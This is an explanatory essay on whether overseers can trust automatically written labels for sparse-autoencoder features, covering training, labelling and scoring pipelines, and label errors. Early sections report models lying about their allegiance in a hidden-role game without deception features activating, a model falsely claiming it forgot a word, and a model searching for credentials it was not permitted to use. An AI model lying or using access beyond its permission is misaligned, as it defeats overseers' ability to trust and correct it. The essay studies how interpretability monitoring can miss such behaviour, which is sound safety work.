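# Can overseers rely on verbal descriptions of AI features if the model's content is nonconceptual?

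## Model features and the words attached to them

Interpretability researchers try to find out how an AI model arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. One common method divides those numbers into features, internal units that researchers treat as each representing one thing. Each feature gets a label, usually written by another AI model, that describes it briefly in ordinary language, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". People who judge a model's safety can then search the labels instead of working through the numbers. Whether they can rely on a label depends on whether words can capture what the feature represents, and whether that label does.

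An auditor who looks for lies by checking whether features labelled "deception" are active could miss them. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment based on a party game in which one player secretly leads a hostile faction. The team gave that role to a language model and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. The team then examined the lying transcripts using Gemma Scope, a public collection of labelled features for Google's Gemma 2 models. In most of these transcripts, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive, and only one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning down a feature labelled "bananas and banana-related concepts" as far as the software allowed stopped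 the model from mentioning bananas, but doing the same to deception-related features did not stop it from lying.

The samples were small (between 2 and 30 trials per model), and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They leave two explanations open: the labels may be wrong, or the lying may come from a computation spread over many features. It is also possible that nothing in the model should have been called "deception", since the game prompt told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found in guessing-game and stock-trading experiments that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without the mechanism that researchers had proposed for it. The auditor needs to know what a feature is and where its label comes from to decide between these explanations.

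### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and a series of layers revises that list step by step. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the usual way of picturing the process, in which the lists form a shared channel called the residual stream. Each component of the model reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. An activation at layer $\ell$ is therefore a running total:

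$$\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{x}^{(0)} + \text{everything the components have added up to layer } \ell$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{(0)}$ is the model's initial encoding of the token. Because the contributions add up, a component early in the model can affect any later one, and a researcher who inspects the stream at a single layer sees the accumulated work of all the layers before it.

Many single neurons, the individual computing elements inside a layer, are hard to label with one description because they respond to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the labelling literature, attribute this to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of many neurons' activity. On that account, the natural unit to label is a direction. A direction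 is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the feature is active to the degree that the activation contains a multiple of that list. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the classic examples of tangled neurons came from architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary design improvements 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret. The best-known study of features in a large language model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), supports the opposite view. It found that 82% of the features sampled from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, had no close counterpart among the neurons of earlier layers (the best match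 correlated at 0.3 or less), and that random features were easier to interpret than random neurons. If Cammarata is right, researchers could label neurons without searching for directions, but the labels could still be wrong.

### The sparse autoencoder

To find the directions, researchers train a second, separate network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how active each feature $i$ is for an activation $\mathbf{x}$:

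$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so that a feature is either off or on to some degree. A decoder then adds up the active features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its activity, together with a constant $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

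Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following quantity small on average over a large sample of activations:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which pushes the network towards using few features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$ is the length of the direction. Without it, training could shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction long.

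This training objective doesn't require features to be readable, because every term is computed from activations and none measures whether a person could say what a feature represents. A dictionary that no one could interpret would score as well as a readable one if it reconstructed the activations as accurately with the same sparsity penalty. Templeton and colleagues call the training score "only a proxy" for interpretable features. When researchers inspected sparse features, they found that the features were often readable.

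Sparsity can also make verbal labels less reliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a simplified mathematical analysis in which the sparsity penalty preserves simple, stable cues that accompany a behaviour and suppresses the more varied activity of the behaviour itself. They then collected features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text, which would be natural candidates for a label like "reasoning". Across 22 set-ups, between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the team inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

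The reconstruction is also partial. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAEs recovered at least 65% of the variation among activations. No feature captures the remaining variation, so it has no label.

The size of the dictionary, which researchers choose, affects which features they find. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that features are nevertheless not merely artefacts of the method. In dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, many features of the small ones recurred in all the larger ones, and a large enough dictionary contained both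 the broad feature and its narrower relatives. The tests used embedding models, which turn text into vectors for purposes such as search, so the result may not fully apply to a chatbot.

### Steering and ablation

A feature that is active whenever bridges come up might still play no part in what the model does about bridges. To find out, researchers intervene. Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs, and ablation means removing one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, write steering as

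$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ the feature's direction scaled to length one, and $c$ the strength of the push, which may be negative. A related technique, clamping, holds a feature at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activity, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

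Ablation can separate features that affect the model's output from features that are active but have little effect. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the words *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, whose likely continuation is "sad". Of the features active on the passage, the two whose removal most weakened that continuation were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Removing some of the most active features had far less effect. One of these responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and another to the word "alone". An overseer who ranked features only by activity would have read a rather different account of the sentence.

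Amplifying a feature does not always produce more of the behaviour its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small Qwen model. Without steering, the model produced disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature did not make them more frequent. At moderate strength the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though coherently in only a minority of replies, and at high strength the disclaimers disappeared. Anthropic reports a similar result in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from an episode in which the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" suppressed the search, often because the model refused to continue. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying a negative connotation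 as well as the idea of the unsafe act.

### Vehicle, content and label

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the world that the network responds to, such as fur or a curved edge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and call what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the country is the content. Here "feature" always means the vehicle, and a label is somebody's attempt to put the feature's content into words.

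Working out a feature's content can take many trials, even when the feature looks simple. Templeton and colleagues noticed one that became active at the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It did the same in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It stayed off when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence, which ruled out typing errors in general. Division by zero and invalid input to a function also activated it. When the team clamped it to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but added that they had not shown it to cover every kind. If they had stopped after the first observation, they would have labeled it "misspelled variable in Python", which fit everything they had seen.

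The gap between vehicle and content matters more for deception. A feature that is active on text about lying may represent lying as a topic, the fact that someone in a story is lying, or the model's own current conduct, and the label "deception" fits all three. Anthropic encountered this problem in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. An automated system picked out features for a list of worrying concepts, including deception, and flagged training transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Anthropic then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. Searching the labels for "deception" can also miss a relevant feature. Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and the model replied that it had.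 They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply, and clamping it upwards made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget.

### Why models write the labels

An SAE produces numbered directions, and verbal descriptions are added later. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three dictionaries. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that dictionaries usually contain between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that studies relying on human inspection typically cover around a hundred. At one minute per feature, one person would need about seven working weeks to inspect the smallest of these dictionaries. In Claude's largest dictionary, some 12 million features were active at least once in a check on ten million tokens, and inspecting them at the same rate would take about 100 working years.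 Testing as thorough as the code-error feature needed would take far longer than a minute per feature.

Researchers therefore use a language model, the explainer, to describe each feature. It receives passages that activate the feature and proposes what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, tests how well the proposal predicts the feature's activity. The resulting descriptions tend to be terse. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which works with a close relative of the SAE, lists the features used in its deception experiments. Three are labelled "reveal" and two are labelled "secret". A reader cannot tell from the labels whether features with the same label share a content or differ in ways the words leave out.

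### Three questions to keep apart

An overseer who doubts a label may doubt that the model has the concept the label uses, that anyone can state the feature's content, or that the label is faithful, meaning true of what the feature represents and does and not merely correlated with it. People easily confuse these doubts. Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify it. Others may have those concepts, so such content may still be describable.

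An old wall thermostat shows why that does not follow. Its metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating below 19 °C. The thermostat has no concept of temperature, or of anything else, yet anybody with a thermometer can state what the strip's bend represents. A labeller who has seen only a log of winter readings, when rooms cool after dark, might write "night-time" on the casing. That label fits nearly every entry in the log, but it is wrong, as holding a candle near the strip at midnight would show. The label is unfaithful even though the content is easy to state, and the thermostat lacks the concept in either case. The label "cold" would be roughly right but would lose most of the detail, because the amount of bend also represents how cold the room is.

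A model can also have a concept that matches no feature in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. For the rest, there was no feature to label, even though every borough has a name. The model may well represent a missing borough by combining several broader features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

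In the deception case, a missing concept is the least likely problem, since Llama 3.3 70B can define deception and discuss it at length. It is harder to tell whether the labels were poor or whether the state behind the lies had a content that "deception" does not convey. Some evidence suggests that the features carry the relevant information even when no single label identifies it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared lie detectors trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors trained on its SAE features at one layer, and the two performed about equally well on most datasets. DeLeeuw and colleagues likewise found that patterns of activity across unlabelled features separated replies in which a model carried out an insider trade from replies in which it refused. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the pattern may reflect the presence of trades in one group of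 replies. In the study's labelled dictionary, the features that best separated the groups included ones for financial transactions and trade-execution code.

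## How a feature gets its label and how the label is scored

Before an explainer can label a feature, software runs the model over a large body of text and records where the feature is active. Whoever sets up the procedure chooses which passages the explainer sees, how long a label may be and what counts as a good prediction when the label is scored. These choices affect which kinds of content get a convincing label.

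### From passages to a sentence

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the procedure, built at the research group EleutherAI. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded the activity of each SAE feature. About 15% of the features in Gemma's dictionaries of 131,000 dropped out because they never became active. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, that share fell to 5%, so the shorter stretches accounted for part of the loss.

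For each remaining feature, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. It puts brackets around the tokens on which the feature is active and lists after each passage how strongly the feature is active on them. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, is instructed to find the pattern, keep its answer "short and concise", and not list possible interpretations. It may ignore uninformative examples. One feature was active in passages containing "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention returns and reversals. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

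Scoring the labels costs more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, a 2025 paper that used this kind of pipeline, reports spending about $50 to label and score 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, including $45 on scoring. That may be one reason why some labels reach users unscored. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, labels one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". The site shows "No Scores" beside this label, which GPT-4o mini wrote.

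### Where the procedure came from

Labelling with free text began with image models. Earlier methods chose a neuron's label from a fixed list of objects, materials and textures, and so could not report anything missing from the list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced a method called MILAN that composes a description instead. It starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the relevant regions marked, and searches for the description $d$ that maximizes

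$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of marked regions. The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe those regions with $d$. The second subtracts credit if people would use $d$ for almost any neuron, which works against empty phrases. The team estimated both probabilities from some 60,000 descriptions by crowd workers. In practice they gave the second term a weight of only 0.2, because at full weight the descriptions stopped being fluent. MILAN could produce labels as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", but when it met unfamiliar things it sometimes called brass instruments noodle dishes or fell back on "similar color patterns".

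Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to text, using GPT-4 both to explain neurons and to score the explanations. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. According to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran GPT-2 over 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. The results were mostly poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had labels that scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect.

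In its summary of the work, OpenAI offered several explanations, including that a neuron might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". In a follow-up experiment, the team searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain. These scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The higher score doesn't show that the neurons were mixing concepts, because the search adjusted each direction until its label predicted its activity better. The search therefore favoured directions that are easy to describe in words, and it left open whether the neurons had contents that words don't capture.

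### Predicting how active a feature is

Bills and colleagues scored a label by simulation. The scorer reads the label and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction $s_t$ for token $t$ is an average of the eleven numbers, weighted by the probability $p_t(k)$ that the scorer gives to each:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_t(k)$$

The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activity $a_t$:

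$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages over all the tokens tested. A score of 1 means predicted and actual activity rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

Simulation is the only common score that rewards a label for predicting how strongly a feature is active, although Feldhus and Kopf point out that rescaling activity to 0–10 already discards some of that detail. They also note that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label. The score also depends on the test passages. Neurons are rarely active, so a random sample contains little activity to predict, and researchers usually mix the passages that activate a feature most strongly with a few random ones. EleutherAI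 showed in a 2024 post that such a mix can fail to expose a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" could still score well, because few of the test passages would contain "stop" in any other setting.

### Active or inactive

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate passages where the feature is active from passages where it is not. They do this because SAE features are inactive almost everywhere, so most of the variation in a feature's activity is between off and on.

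In detection scoring, the scorer sees the label and a shuffled handful of whole passages, and marks each as activating or not. The basic score is its accuracy:

$$\text{detection} = \frac{\text{passages classified correctly}}{\text{passages shown}}$$

In fuzzing, each passage arrives with some tokens already marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia computes the fuzzing score as

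$$\text{fuzzing} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of passages on which the feature is active, $TP$ the number of those that the scorer accepts, $N$ the number on which it is inactive, with random tokens marked, and $TN$ the number of those that it rejects. The website uses 100 passages of each kind and draws the active ones evenly from ten levels of activity. Guessing earns 0.5.

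The two scores can differ widely. One Gemma label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the label, but it could not predict from a whole passage whether the feature would be active, because nearly any passage contains such a verb.

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that need no explicit yes or no. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the active passages lie closer to the label. Surprisal scoring measures how much the label $z$ helps a language model to predict a passage $x$, compared with a stock label $\tilde{z}$ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

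$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

For both, the score is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. The table gives the team's cost estimates and the rank correlation of each score with human ratings of 81 labels. The cost estimates assume Llama 70B as the scorer for every method except the embedding method.

| Score | Task of the scorer | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
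|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict activity at every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick out the activating passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Check the marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Compare vectors of label and passage | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Predict the passage with and without the label | not stated | 0.34 |

In their tests on Gemma, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both. The typical label is therefore informative but falls well short of fully describing when its feature is active.

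### Ten texts and a perfect detection score

A yes-or-no score leaves out how strongly a feature is active. Suppose a feature tracks how angry a message is, and its activity on ten messages is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The label "angry messages" picks out the last five without a mistake, so it scores 100% on detection.

Now use the same label to predict how active the feature will be. All it can do is separate the two groups, so the best prediction is 0 for each calm message and 6, the average of the active five, for each angry one. The actual activity has a variance of 13 and the predictions have a variance of 9. For predictions of this kind, the squared correlation is the share of the variance they account for:

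$$r^2 = \frac{9}{13} \approx 0.69, \qquad r \approx 0.83$$

The label misses the other 31%, and all of it lies among the five angry messages.

The loss looks larger when measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Half the messages have activity 0, and each of the other five values occurs once in ten, so learning a message's exact activity is worth

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 5 \cdot \frac{1}{10}\log_2 10 \approx 2.16 \text{ bits}$$

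The label supplies 1 of them. The remaining 1.16 bits say how angry the message is, so everything that the label loses is degree.

Real features are active far less than half the time, which strengthens Paulo and colleagues' argument. If this feature kept its five levels but was active on only a tiny fraction of messages, the missed share of the variance would fall towards $8/(8+36)$, or about 18%, where 8 is the variance among the angry messages and 36 is the square of their average level. On/off prediction then captures most of the variance, but it does so because almost every message is calm. An overseer who searches for angry messages mainly needs to know which are mild and which are extreme. The label predicts 6 for every angry message, so it accounts for none of the variation among them.

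The lost content can still be put into words. The label "angry messages, more active the angrier they are" would recover much of it, but the extra words don't raise the detection score, so an explainer has no scoring incentive to add them. This fits a result from the pipeline itself, where the median fuzzing and detection scores fell by only 0.01 when Paulo and colleagues stopped showing the explainer how strongly each token activated the feature.

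### Labels for what a feature does to the output

All these scores test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not whether it describes the feature's effect on the model's output. For some features, the effect is easier to describe. In the small language model Pythia, EleutherAI found a feature that was active on function words and punctuation, with no visible pattern. The explainer could not label it well until the team also showed it the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants.

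Bills and colleagues had already proposed a score that takes effects into account. In ablation scoring, researchers replace a neuron's activity with the activity the scorer predicted from the label, and measure how much the model's output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\; m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x, n = \mu),\; m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ the predicted activity of neuron $n$, $\mu$ its average activity, and $D$ a measure of the distance between two sets of next-token probabilities. A score of 1 means the swap did not change the model's output, and 0 means the label's predictions did no better than the average activity. The label "angry messages" leaves out the degree of anger, which would lower its score only if the degree affected what the model wrote. Atkinson and Feucht report that the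 team mostly used correlation instead, because ablation scoring took a lot of compute and correlation seemed a reasonable substitute.

Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, uses steering. The model writes one continuation of a prompt $x$ while researchers amplify the feature, and another without interference. The score is the amount by which the first text makes the label $z$ easier to guess:

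$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

where $i$ is the steered text and $g$ the normal one. Strong enough steering makes any model repeat itself, which is easy to describe, so the comparison has to hold the strength of the intervention fixed. The team found a slight negative correlation between this score and fuzzing. Features that are hard to label by their inputs tended to be somewhat easier to label by their effects.

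Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels from the output side as well as scoring them there. Their cheaper method multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

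LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The largest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the explainer writes a label from that list. A second method amplifies the feature and records which tokens this promotes or suppresses most. To test a label, the team gave a judge model three sets of text, one written with the labelled feature amplified and two written with random other features amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

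Labels written from activating passages were better at predicting inputs, and output-based labels did better on the judge's test, by margins of up to 15–30%. Combining the two worked best overall. For features of the residual stream, the best combinations reached about 66% on the judge's test, so many labels still didn't identify what their feature does. One feature's inputs and outputs made sense only when considered together. It was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. They judged 41 pairs similar and 13 unrelated. In the other 46, one label was broader than the other or the two described different aspects of the feature.

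Features can also be labeled without an explainer or passages. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the numbers fixed in training. They compare the direction a feature reads from with the model's encoding of each input token and, like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, compare the direction it writes to with the output scores. One Gemma feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", and needs no further label. But only about 24–26% of features in the two Gemma models they tested promoted a coherent group of tokens like this. That share depends on thresholds they chose, and a feature that fails the test may still represent something that can be recognized only from a whole sentence. Other features may mainly control attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, so a label that names a topic would be the wrong kind of description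 for them.

### Explainers that experiment and explainers that train

An explainer that sees one batch of passages and answers once can't check its guess. MAIA, a system for image models that Atkinson and Feucht describe, proposes a hypothesis, tests it by generating or editing images and measuring the neuron's activity, then tries again. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies a similar loop to features of Gemma 2 2B, with separate tools for generating, refining and ranking hypotheses. Repeated testing is closer to how researchers identified the code-error feature in Claude, where each new test ruled out a plausible label. More reasoning without new evidence seems to help less. EleutherAI found that asking the explainer to reason step by step produced vaguer labels.

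The research group Transluce instead trained its explainers. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the candidate with the best simulation score for each neuron, and trained the explainer to produce similar labels. They then had the trained explainer write 25 candidates for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons and again kept the one with the best score, at a cost of about 5 cents per neuron. On 100 neurons, the automatic labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels from a human expert who could revise each one to raise its score.

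The scorer in that comparison was a trained model, and the researchers warn that such a scorer can learn patterns linking labels to activity that people would not see. A label might score well even if a human reader would learn little from it. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the scorer, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, though the automatic labels still scored higher. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own features and found that the models succeeded partly because they had access to their own internals.

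### Choices that favour content easy to put into words

The passages that activate a feature most strongly are often the most alike, which makes them the easiest to describe in a tidy sentence. Paulo and colleagues' explainer labelled one feature from its top passages as being about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When the explainer was given passages from the feature's whole range of activation, the label also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Sampling the whole range can also lower the score. For a feature about food and leftovers, the passages were so mixed that the explainer's label scored 0.54 on detection, down from 0.89. Choi and colleagues used only top passages, and acknowledge that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activity. In the example of the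 angry messages, the top passages would all be furious and would not show that the feature also responds to mild annoyance.

Because the passages are short, Paulo and colleagues also expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. An explainer that sees only a short extract also cannot tell that a feature responds to a token's position in the full text. EleutherAI found such features in GPT-2, though they made up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer. Their content is easy to state ("near the start of the text"), so if the pipeline mislabels them, the cause is what it shows the explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that their output-based methods may also struggle with features for position, and can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express.

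Short labels leave little room for degree, exceptions or conditions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features labelled by human experts and found that the average label was 2.98 words long. McCann argues that detection scores encourage generic labels because they never test whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. Paulo and colleagues consider shorter labels generally more useful and plan to take length into account in future scores. If they do, a label that spells out how a feature's activity varies will have to score better in other respects to make up for its length.

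Explainers also seem biased toward familiar topics. One of Choi and colleagues' neurons was active on fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", in several languages and in the middle of words. The explainer's five proposals included "official documentation" and "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.01 and 0.08. Only one proposal listed the fragments, and it scored 0.86. This is a single case, and scoring corrected the error, but only because one of the five proposals was right. If the explainer never proposes a feature's actual pattern, the scorer has no correct label to select.

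Paulo and colleagues recommend filtering out low-scoring labels. An overseer who searches the remaining labels then sees mostly features whose inputs a short sentence can describe. But a feature whose label is discarded may still be describable in words. For example, the Pythia feature that promotes "she" and "her" would probably have failed a filter based on its activating passages, although a short phrase describes its effect on the model's output.

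## How often labels turn out wrong, and why

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report that a feature that seemed to represent coffee was also active on coffins. They tried to repeat the main results of Templeton and colleagues on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, and could find features and steer with them. But the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

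A feature could end up with the wrong label for several reasons. Training may have produced a feature that covers only part of a concept or mixes several. The explainer may have missed the pattern (here, perhaps, that both words begin with "coff"). The scoring may have been too weak to expose the mistake, for instance because no test passage mentioned a funeral. Or the feature may have a definite content that is hard to put into words. Researchers can fix the first three problems with better dictionaries, explainers and tests, so only the last would suggest that a feature's content is inexpressible. That seems unlikely for coffee and coffins, since "words beginning with *coff*" is easy to say.

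### A diagnosis of 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues' DECODE project roughly estimates how common some of these faults are. Three interpretability researchers each sorted a whole dictionary of Gemma 2 9B features into five categories. For each feature, they could consult 20 passages, drawn evenly from four levels of activity, and three labels from different explainers.

| Category | Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
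|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The labels match the passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Noisy Activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | The labels omit a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |

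On these figures, about half the features had good labels, and most of the others had a fault in the feature itself. But each expert worked for only about two hours and gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those decisions sorted the rest. To check the results, one of the researchers worked with Claude Opus 4.8 to judge all 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. On a measure that averages performance over the five categories, where 1 is perfect, the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29. The test was hard because the software had deliberately shown the experts ambiguous features.

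The classifiers also marked a larger share of features as noisy than the experts did. Excluding cases of splitting, the experts judged 26–29% of the features they categorized by hand to be noisy, but the share in the final counts was 44–47%. Some of that increase may be correct, because the software sent features with low-scoring labels straight to the stage where noise was one of the options. The exact proportions are doubtful, but all three experts found noise to be the most common fault.

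Features looked much better explained when judged mainly by their label scores than when judged by experts. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with rules based mainly on the scores, the rules caught 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as Well-Explained, while the experts' sessions caught 67–87%. Only one expert consulted the scores to confirm a judgment, and the scores never changed that expert's mind.

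Even an expert can find it hard to tell whether a label fits. One expert rejected the label "missing" for a feature because few of its passages seemed to match, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to anchoring, because this expert had read the labels before the passages. Another possible explanation is that the label was good but hard to recognize as such.

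### Features that training cuts badly

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, as the "San Francisco" feature did in Claude. Many splits are useful because the narrower features match recognizable parts of the broad concept, but others have arbitrary boundaries. Chanin and colleagues use the term "absorption" for a pattern in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature is active instead.

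One of the DECODE experts found that feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently never on "state". Feature 13256 was active only on "state", so its label, "references to 'state'", is accurate. A label about the prefix would look accurate for feature 13143 but would miss the apparent exception, which the expert noticed only by comparing the two features.

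The sparsity penalty gives training a reason to produce such gaps. Suppose that the prefix and the word "state" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. If both features are active at strength 1 whenever "state" appears, the penalty is proportional to

$$1 + 1 = 2$$

Training can instead build the prefix direction into the "state" feature and switch the prefix feature off for that word. The combined direction has length

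$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

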